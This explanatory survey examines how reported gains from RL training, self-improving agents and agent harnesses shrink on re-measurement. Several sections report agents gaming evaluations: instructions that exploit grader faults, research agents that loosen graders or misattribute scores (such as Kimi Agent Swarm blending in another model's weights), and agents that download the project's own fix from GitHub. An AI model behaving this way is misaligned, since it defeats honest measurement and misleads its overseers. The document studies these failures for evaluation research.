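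## 2025 and 2026: gains from reinforcement learning and self-improving agents, re-measured

After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many research groups tried to give small open models similar reasoning skills. They often used reinforcement learning, started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and tested the result on math contests. Within months, other researchers re-measured these gains and found that many shrank or disappeared. In 2026 the same happened to gains reported for agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions.

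### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to one problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the stored solution and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, the group average is 0.25, so the right answers get a positive advantage and the wrong ones a negative one. GRPO makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, using the same kind of clipped objective as PPO. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

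Reinforcement learning can raise a score by teaching the model to solve new problems. It can also teach the model to put its answer where the grader looks for it, or to finish before it reaches the length limit. Both kinds of gain come from real changes to the weights, but a better prompt or a longer limit could have produced the second kind without training.

### Baselines that started too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with scores from Qwen's developers or from standardized tests. In most of the papers, this baseline score was much too low. Likely causes included unsuitable answer formats, faulty answer extraction, poor sampling temperatures and short output limits. In quite a few cases, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the properly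 measured baseline.

*RL for Reasoning in LLMs with One Training Example* reported that training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the model before this training at 51.7%. With that baseline, the gain falls from about 38 points to 22.

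This subtraction is also an unequal comparison, because the two scores come from different teams that used different settings. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. The trained model's score under those settings is the missing cell in the two-by-two grid, and Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers so that others could fill it in. Until someone does, the size of these gains is unknown, but that doesn't mean they are zero.

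The choice of template may explain some of the low baselines. A template is fixed text around the question, such as an instruction to reason before answering. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions better with a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 models did best without one. Testing a Qwen2.5 model with a template before reinforcement learning may therefore give an artificially low baseline, and part of the later gain may come from the model adapting to the template.

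### Which gains survived a retest

Contest scores are also noisy. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each. On small tests, scores for the same model had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

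They then retested published models, using the best settings for each one. They averaged ten runs on the small contests and three on the larger tests. Each cell below gives the score before and after reinforcement learning:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 29.7% | 22.3 → 24.7% | 84.9 → 84.2% |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0% | 22.3 → 30.3% | 84.9 → 87.8% |
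| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0% | 8.7 → 8.8% | 64.3 → 79.4% |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7% | 0.0 → 15.7% | 64.6 → 83.9% |

Further reinforcement learning rarely improved R1-Distill, a small model already trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. That judgment is a close one, because another model, FastCuRL, scored 36.3% and 27.0% on the two AIME exams and matched DeepScaleR on MATH-500.

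Reinforcement learning did much more for base models. The 7B models in the retest gained 12 to 19 points on MATH-500. Qwen's own instruction-tuned models usually still did better, and the math version scored 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, beating its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of the six tests.

Oat-Zero's gain on the 2024 AIME didn't carry over to the 2025 exam. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting to older tests. It might also reflect how hard the newer exam is for these models, because a small improvement is hard to detect when a model solves fewer than three of 30 problems.

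Training on written solutions from stronger models gave more consistent gains. OpenThinker, trained this way, scored 26.0% on the 2025 AIME, while the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from scored 7.3%. The improvement is useful to anyone who runs the small model, but it is partly due to the larger model that wrote the solutions.

### Rewards for wrong and random answers

A drug trial uses a placebo to find out how much patients would improve without the active ingredient. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, did something similar for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried less and less information about the right answer, and kept the training problems and other details the same. Their untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The last column below replaces that baseline with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured:

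| The model gets a reward for | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% | 14.2 |
| Its own most common answer before training | 27.1 | 76.5% | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% | 9.2 |
| Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 63.2% | −1.1 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the 29-point gain from correct ones, so the information in the correct rewards added only about eight points. Crediting the whole gain to learning from correct answers would therefore be wrong. The last column is only a rough guide because it mixes two teams' settings, but it suggests that better settings could have supplied much of the gain.

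Random and wrong rewards helped mainly Qwen models. They had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards. Many papers had tested their methods mainly or only on Qwen. When Shao and colleagues tried two of these methods, including training on a single problem, on other model families, they often found no gain.

### What random rewards bring out

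Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code to work through math problems in about 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. After training with random or wrong rewards, the model used code in more than 90% of its answers. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* concludes that much of the training simply gets these Qwen models to use code reasoning more often.

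Simple arithmetic shows how far this explanation goes. With the original shares, the two accuracies give the baseline:

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4

If the model used code in every answer and its accuracy with and without code stayed the same, it would score 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, so using code more often explains at most about half of the gain. The rest must come from better accuracy within each kind of answer, with or without code, perhaps because the training strengthened other habits.

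Changing the prompt, without any training, can raise scores nearly as much as random rewards do. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same team reports that a prompt with irrelevant text raised this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Most of the gain from random rewards therefore came from latent ability.

Random rewards favor no answer over another, so it is still odd that they have a consistent effect. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. Suppose clipping sets the upper limit at 1.2 times a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12. Beyond that point, a high reward no longer raises its probability, but a low reward still lowers it. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1, so clipping never blocks its increases. Over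 many updates, this shifts the model further toward the outputs it already tended to produce.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same drift in a much simpler setting, where a program chooses between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO came to favor whichever action it was more likely to choose at the start, while the older algorithm REINFORCE did not. This supports the explanation and means that a surprising result may come from the algorithm rather than from language models in general.

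Memorized test questions may be another part of the answer. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word and then solved it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random, inverted and deliberately wrong rewards, and attributed the unreliable results to contamination. The AIME scores fit this account. On the 2024 exam, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the alternatives, which changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

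Later studies disagree about how much memorization matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) considers contamination unlikely in its experiments because its training data is absent from the sources that Qwen's developers list. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are, and warns that this can't replace informative rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes part of the conclusion, because the answer could also have changed by chance or because the model began to use code.

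*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It tested several of the surprising claims, including that one example is enough and that rewards needn't be accurate, and found that the outcome depends on how familiar the model is with the task. Correct rewards matter much more when the task is new to the model. This fits the Qwen results well, and the revised "Spurious Rewards" says that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any improvement in capability.

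### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Another group of methods leaves the weights unchanged and lets an agent improve the text or software around the model. The agent attempts some practice tasks, and a language model reads the records and proposes a change to the prompt, the memory, the harness or a "skill", which is a set of written instructions for a kind of task. The method then tests the agent with the change, usually keeps it if the score rises, and repeats.

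*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such methods with six models, from the small GPT-5.4 nano to Kimi-K3. Most published results come from a single run of a method, but Zeng and colleagues ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and tested each resulting agent eight or 16 times. This took 1,030 complete runs and over two million attempts at test tasks.

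They also surveyed the results in nine papers that introduced such methods. Across 171 comparisons, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of uncertainty, and only six were averages over more than one run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two kinds of chance affect these scores. The same finished agent gets a different score each time someone tests it, with a standard deviation σ. And if someone runs the whole improvement process again, it produces a different agent, whose true quality varies with a standard deviation τ. To detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods, a tester needs this many runs of each:

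N ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

The usual choices are z₁ = 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On Terminal-Bench, where agents solve tasks by typing computer commands, a typical single run had a combined standard deviation of about 4.1 points. For the median published lead of 3.4 points, this gives:

2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 22.8

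A fair comparison therefore needs 23 runs of each method, or 181 for a lead of 1.2 points, the lower quartile of published leads. Other benchmarks are less noisy, and five runs are enough for the median lead on SpreadsheetBench.

One run on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 runs of each of two methods would use about two billion. Retesting the finished agents reduces the noise with fewer tokens. It shrinks σ but not τ, and σ is the larger of the two on Terminal-Bench. With many tests of each agent, about three runs per method would be enough.

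Zeng and colleagues simulated a typical results table, with one run and one test per method. On Terminal-Bench, the table identified the best of four methods only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. Picking the wrong method there would matter little to a user, though, because the methods' averages were within a few points of each other for most of the models tested.

### One sentence in place of a whole method

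Some published gains are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest ones on 12 benchmarks with three models. They read the improved instructions, picked the one-sentence rule that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that rule to the original agent. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark where the gain was above three points, the rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

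The rule usually exploited a fault in the test. SpreadsheetBench's released grader read formula cells without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The improved agents had learned to write the computed values instead. With GPT-5.4 nano, the scores were:

| | Released grader | Repaired grader |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 33.5% | 58.0% |
| Improved instructions | 64.6% | 64.7% |

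The gain was 31 points with the faulty grader and under seven with the repaired one. A sentence telling the agent to write values and avoid formulas was enough to reach 62.5% with the faulty grader. On another test, LiveMathematicianBench, 85 questions had an option saying that one of the other options was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was the right answer every time.

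Only the instructions changed in these comparisons, so they did cause the higher scores, but it is a mistake to describe the gain as better spreadsheet work or better mathematics. On the benchmarks with faulty evaluations, repairing the evaluation cut the median gain from 17.6 points to 0.8. When Zeng and colleagues reran the methods that rewrite text, using the repaired graders from the start, the large gains did not return.

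Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each rule for the one-sentence test after reading the improved instructions. The test therefore shows that one sentence is enough to produce most of the gain, but not that the other instructions are worthless. The test also failed on LiveMathematicianBench, where the sentence recovered between none and half of the gain. The models often ignored the sentence there, while the longer instructions gave a reason for the rule and repeated it just before the answer.

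A few gains remained. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, one method still gained 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because it had become better at finding the right articles. On HoVer, a fact-checking test in which the audit found no fault, better search strategies added 8 to 13 points.

The largest gains that remained after re-measurement, of 16 to 32 points, came from methods that rewrote the harness for ALFWorld, a simulated household. The original harness had kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and changing that setting alone added 29 points in one run. The improvement is real, but it repeats the pattern of the 2010s, when new methods looked impressive compared with poorly configured baselines.

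### Helpful changes exist but are hard to pick out

Zeng and colleagues argue that self-improving agents stall mainly because their tests don't separate good changes from bad ones, rather than because good changes are hard to propose. To check this, they had a model write 100 skills after studying ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and individual skills ranged from 41.9% to 57.5%.

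The best skill's lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would still beat the average by perhaps six to ten points. The researchers' main analysis allows for luck. It picks the best skill for each task, which gives an estimated success rate of 61.8%, and compares this with the 58.4% that the same procedure would give if all the skills were equal. The 3.4-point difference is their evidence that some skills really help. Under other assumptions about how much the skills vary, the difference ranges from 2.2 to 6.4 points, and the lowest figure could be due to chance. Some skills therefore probably help, but the benefit is modest.

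There is stronger evidence that the methods can't identify better skills. Using a second set of 100 skills, the researchers tested whether several selection procedures could pick the better of two skills from one or two attempts per task. Choosing by score was right 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

Errors of this kind accumulate as an agent keeps accepting changes that scored well by luck, because the winner's curse applies in every round. In 16 runs on Terminal-Bench, the agents recorded gains of about seven to nine points. When Zeng and colleagues retested the same agents on the same tasks, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

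These selection experiments cover only Terminal-Bench. Zeng and colleagues also point out that program-evolution methods have made steady progress in areas with deterministic scoring, such as speeding up GPU code. With such scoring, a system can measure small improvements reliably and build on them.

### Rules for an automated researcher

An agent that trains other models has even more ways to raise a score without improving the model. Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, studied agents that get a base model, one graphics processor and 12 hours to produce a better version. They wrote 12 categories of rules for auditing such agents. Seven of them cover changes that could pass for model improvement:

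| Change | Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Searching for the temperature or length limit with the best score | Settings that the benchmark fixes before any run |
| Stopping | Looking through failed answers for new stop tokens | Repairing a proven fault the same way for every model |
| Template | Forcing a thinking prefix or adding a custom system prompt | A template that all systems share from the start |
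| Grader | Accepting looser matches or counting crashes as passes | Fixing a confirmed bug, then retesting every method |
| Sample | Dropping failures or testing only easy questions | A subset chosen in advance |
| Repeated runs | Reporting only the highest score | Reporting every score, with the average and the maximum |
| Attribution | Reporting a larger model's score as a smaller model's | Reference scores with clear labels |

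The other five categories cover the origin of the weights, the training data, help from other models, access to test answers, and the disclosure of failures. Many of the forbidden changes are harmless or even useful in themselves. For example, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model. This is compatible with the first rule if the tester tunes the old and new models equally and settles the values before the final test. An agent must not tune only its own model and then report the result as a gain from training.

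A system called Kimi Agent Swarm was supposed to improve a base model's answers to medical questions. It averaged the weights of several versions it had trained, then mixed in 20% of the weights of Qwen's official instruction-tuned model because this scored better. The final model's score therefore depended partly on training that Qwen's developers had done.

Du and colleagues measured how often agents broke the rules, and whether a controlled interface for data, training and testing would help. Every harness ran on the same model, Kimi-K3, so the results say nothing about Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models:

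| Harness | Experiments with a violation | Average score of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 32.9% | 43.3 |
| Codex with the interface | 10.5% | 43.5 |
| Claude Code | 8.2% | 43.7 |
| Claude Code with the interface | 4.7% | 51.3 |
| RSI-Master | 0.0% | 54.5 |

The interface reduced violations without lowering the average score. The audit found no violations for RSI-Master, the team's own system, but it could have missed some. An AI agent searched the records, and human experts rechecked everything it flagged, so the count would leave out any violation the agent overlooked.

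RSI-Master returns whichever permitted version of the model scored highest, so even with rules against cheating, luck can inflate its results (the winner's curse). Du and colleagues also conclude that advice from a human expert can speed up progress. They report that such advice raised one run's score on the 2025 AIME from 23.33% to 26.67%, a gain of one correct answer on a test of 30 problems.

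## 2025 and 2026: how much of an agent's score belongs to the software around the model

Changing one setting in the ALFWorld harness raised an agent's score by 29 points without changing the model. Few people doubt that a badly configured harness can lower a score that much, but it is less clear whether the harnesses that companies and researchers normally use differ as much, or whether the choice of harness matters more than the choice of model. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this by running the same models in different harnesses, and their conclusions seem incompatible at first.

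### One coding task, step by step

SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a bug report from a real open-source project, together with the project's code, and hidden tests check the repair. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran three common harnesses on it: Claude Code, the open-source product OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which its developers kept small on purpose. A run goes roughly like this:

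1. The harness opens a copy of the code in a container (an isolated environment) and writes the first prompt. Besides the bug report, the prompt contains general instructions and descriptions of the tools. These take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line.
2. The model replies with text that requests an action, such as searching the code for the name of a function.
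3. The harness finds the request in the text, checks that the agent has permission, and runs the command. If the request is malformed, one harness may ask the model to try again, while another may end the run.
4. The harness adds the output to the history of the run, sometimes in shortened form. It then sends the history back to the model, which remembers nothing between calls.
5. The cycle repeats, often for a long time. On hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. When the history gets too long for the model to read, Claude Code and OpenCode condense it. mini-SWE-agent can't do this, so the run ends.
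6. The run also ends when the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps or time. Some harnesses make the model check its work first. The grader then runs the hidden tests on the changed code.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues overstate the harness's role when they conclude from this loop that reliability on long tasks is a property of the harness. They argue that a better model may make fewer mistakes, but the harness determines what happens after one. However, a strong model can often read an error message in the history and correct itself. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks with mini-SWE-agent, which has very few mechanisms for recovering from errors, compared with 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode.

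### The three-by-three experiment

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested their claim by running three models in three harnesses of their own on 100 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness sent the model its whole history, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness summarized old steps, retrieved the relevant ones, simplified the tool descriptions and retried after temporary failures. The full harness also made the model check each step, detected repeated actions and could return a run to an earlier state.

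| | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean. The experiment uses it in two directions:

HV(M) = variance of model M's scores across the harnesses

MV(H) = variance of the models' scores in harness H

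GLM-5.1's mean score is 58.2%, and its variance across the harnesses is 29.6. The variance across harnesses averages 18.5 for the three models, 7.8 times the average variance across models within a harness, which is 2.4. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5.

The models' ranking also changed with the harness. Each of three pairs of models was compared across three pairs of harnesses, and in six of the nine comparisons the model that scored higher in one harness scored lower in the other.

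### What the ratio of 7.8 depends on

Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose these models because they were nearly tied on a public coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6. They state that their claim covers only models of comparable ability, and the result depends heavily on that restriction. If a weaker model replaced Kimi K2.6 and scored 20 points lower than Kimi in every harness, the harness variance would stay the same, but the model variance would be 5.6 times as large as the harness variance.

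The minimal harness raises the ratio because it deliberately leaves out retries, summaries and every kind of checking. If that harness is excluded, the same formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

Another problem is that the formula includes the interaction between model and harness in both averages. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, notes this and recommends reporting the interaction separately. In the table above, the harness then accounts for 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. About three quarters of what the experiment counted as model variance is therefore interaction, which means the three models differed more in how well they suited each harness than in general strength.

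The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. With three harnesses, any two models can swap places in either none or two of the three comparisons between harnesses, so six is the highest possible count for three models. If three equally good models finished in random order in every harness, the average would be 4.5 reversals. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a point, which is one outcome in 200. If Kimi K2.6 had one fewer success in the improved harness, it would have tied with GPT-5.4 there, and two reversals would have disappeared.

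The gains from better harnesses are better supported. Every model improved at both steps, and the two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point. The experiment shows that adding basic error handling and checking to a bare harness can raise scores by about ten points, but it is much weaker evidence about the difference between two finished products.

### Large effects on public benchmarks

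Public test results contain harness effects of similar size. Epoch AI reported that changing the harness shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11 points for GPT-5. It says harnesses matter most for weaker models.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. A harness built for the task scored higher than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct.

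Kapoor and colleagues also say that harnesses greatly affect cost. In their example, SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, for accuracies two points apart. Because both the model and the harness changed, these two runs can't show which was responsible for the ninefold difference. The team also discarded results from a harness that came with the official code of tau-bench, because its prompt included real test examples and so leaked answers.

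One of the largest harness effects is on CORE-Bench. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists the model at 33.3% with the general-purpose harness and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. With Claude Code it scored 77.8%, 44 points above the lowest result, and the run cost $87, about half as much as with CORE-Agent. But four Claude models differed nearly as much with the same harness, ranging from 42.2% to 77.8% on the page *Claude Code*.

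Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, used the leaderboard's data to study price as well as accuracy. In the strongest cases, a specialized harness matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of progress. They also fitted a statistical model that predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of the run. Adding the name of the harness improved its predictions more than adding the name of the language model.

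The evidence for that result is limited. Most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, and most comparisons use the same baseline, a general-purpose harness that requires the model to write Python code for every action. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a different baseline would have changed many of the results.

### A comparison with predictions written in advance

Starace (2026) wrote down four predictions before collecting the data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require searching the web and reading files. The study ran five models in three harnesses on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

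ReAct is the simplest of the three harnesses, a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. In the planner-actor-rater harness, the model plays all three roles, and the rater can send work back. In the planner-executor harness, the model writes a complete plan before it gets any tools.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At Level 1, at least one model's best and worst harness differ by 10 points or more | Supported: 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 |
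| Stronger models depend less on the harness | Failed at Level 2, where Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Supported only for Anthropic's models |
| Planner-executor helps most on questions with attached documents | Failed |

The largest gap was 28 points at Level 2, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. These scores leave out runs that failed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service returned web pages. Leaving them out seems reasonable, because the fault had nothing to do with the design of the harness, but counting them as wrong answers would halve the study's main result to 14 points.

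The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Tools are part of a harness, so the 28 points may still be a harness effect, but Starace acknowledges that the value of planning or rating can't be determined from them. All the models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off, contrary to the original plan. A harness that makes the model plan may help less when the model already plans unprompted, just as step-by-step prompts did little for o3 Mini.

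### Memory limits and internet access

Two tests with the same model and harness can differ in the computer they run on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a Terminal-Bench 2.0 experiment that varied only the memory and processor limits. When Anthropic strictly enforced the limits the benchmark recommends for each task, the system shut down any container that exceeded its allowance even briefly, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, only 0.5% failed that way, and the score was six points higher.

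The six points have two sources. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that the limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models start by installing large software packages, which exhausts the memory under strict limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch, so the limits help determine which model scores higher. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of under three points unless the testers documented and matched the resource conditions.

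Internet access can matter far more. In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access downloaded the project's own repair from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Someone comparing a harness that had a web tool with one that didn't could have mistaken the downloaded repairs for better engineering.

### When the best harness depends on the model

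Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, crossed four models with four general-purpose harnesses and repeated every task four times. With two additional systems and some stress tests, they collected 52,168 runs on six benchmarks. The average scores on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified were:

| | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1% | 32.2% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
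| MiniMax M3 | 31.1% | 62.8% | 52.2% | 30.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% | 26.7% |

A tester who used only Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, would rank DeepSeek first and Kimi last. With OpenCode, MiniMax comes first, Kimi second and DeepSeek third. Splitting the variance as before attributes about a third to the model, a third to the harness and a third to the interaction between them, although some of the last third is chance. A single ratio of harness to model variance therefore describes such a table poorly.

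The best harness also depends on the task. MiniMax did worst with Codex CLI on these repairs but best with it on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with very long histories. There it scored 87% with Codex CLI and between 13% and 24% with the other three harnesses.

The study also recorded whether each run ended normally and delivered something the grader could use. Whether a run did so often had little to do with how well it scored. On ClawMark, which simulates office work over several days, all of Kimi's runs in Codex CLI ended properly, but their average score was 12 out of 100. In DeepAgents, only 53% ended properly, but the average score was 59.

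### Swaps that changed very little

Other comparisons found small effects. In February 2026, METR tested whether its simple harnesses had led it to underestimate models. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions and other copies rate them.

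METR then used the bootstrap, resampling its data at random many times, to see how stable the differences were. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

METR suggests that the commercial harnesses had no advantage because their makers designed them for work with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although nobody was there to answer. The test is good evidence against a very large harness effect, but a moderate one is still possible, because METR adapted both products imperfectly and didn't try GPT-5-Codex, the version of the model made for Codex.

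Liu and Han provide the strongest evidence on this side, because they also measured how much results change when nothing changes. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many tasks went from pass to fail or the reverse between two runs:

| Difference between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
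|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Another harness | 13% |
| Another model | 26% |

No harness led consistently. On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

Repeated runs also showed that a single run can falsely suggest a harness effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run on the larger set. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points. Over both runs combined, the lead was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

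A test with 45 tasks has only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of 13 points, and even one with 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about five points or more. The gain that Zhipu AI advertises for its own harness over Claude Code is smaller than either, at 2.4 points.

The harnesses differed more clearly in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found the same pattern in a smaller test, where the harness changed token costs by a factor of 40 but success rates by at most eight points.

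### How both results can hold

Much of the disagreement comes from which harnesses the researchers compared. *When Agents Fail* and Liu and Han used the same 45 tasks, and both tested one combination, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, which scored 22% in the first study and 24% in the second. The large effects in *When Agents Fail* on these tasks came mostly from DeepAgents and Codex CLI, which did badly with MiniMax and Kimi. Liu and Han tested neither harness. OpenCode and Pi CLI were never more than 11 points apart on these tasks, although on ClawMark, Kimi scored 70 in OpenCode and 12 in Pi CLI.

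A harness can also look poor because it is badly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Large differences in accuracy are common when one harness lacks something basic or handles a particular model badly, but differences among harnesses that work properly are usually small.

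The result depends just as much on which models a study compares. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model both in its own company's harness and in a shared one, Terminus-2. Scores spanned 45 points across models and about nine across harnesses, a ratio of 5.2. But the models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues had picked three that were nearly tied. Nine points can easily be more than the gap between two leading models, so both studies may be right about the models they tested.

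Liu and Han's data allow a rough test of the claim about comparable models. Four of their seven models solved between 18 and 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in every run. For these four, averaging the repeated runs and applying the formulas for HV and MV gives a model variance more than twice the harness variance. With so few tasks, chance accounts for much of both figures, but the result doesn't support the view that harnesses generally affect scores more than models do when the models are comparable.

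Averages also hide effects that cancel out. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by eight or nine points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, apparently in part because it doesn't let the model continue when an answer reaches the length limit. But OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. Averaged over all seven models, the three harnesses scored within two points of each other.

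It is unclear whether harnesses will matter less as models improve. Epoch AI's observation about weaker models suggests they will, as do the nearly equal scores of Claude Opus 5.5 in three harnesses. On GAIA, however, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a more elaborate harness. That is a weak counterexample because the tools differed and the reasoning mode was missing, but it is the only result here that came from testing a prediction made in advance.

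### One harness, a disclosure card or a grid

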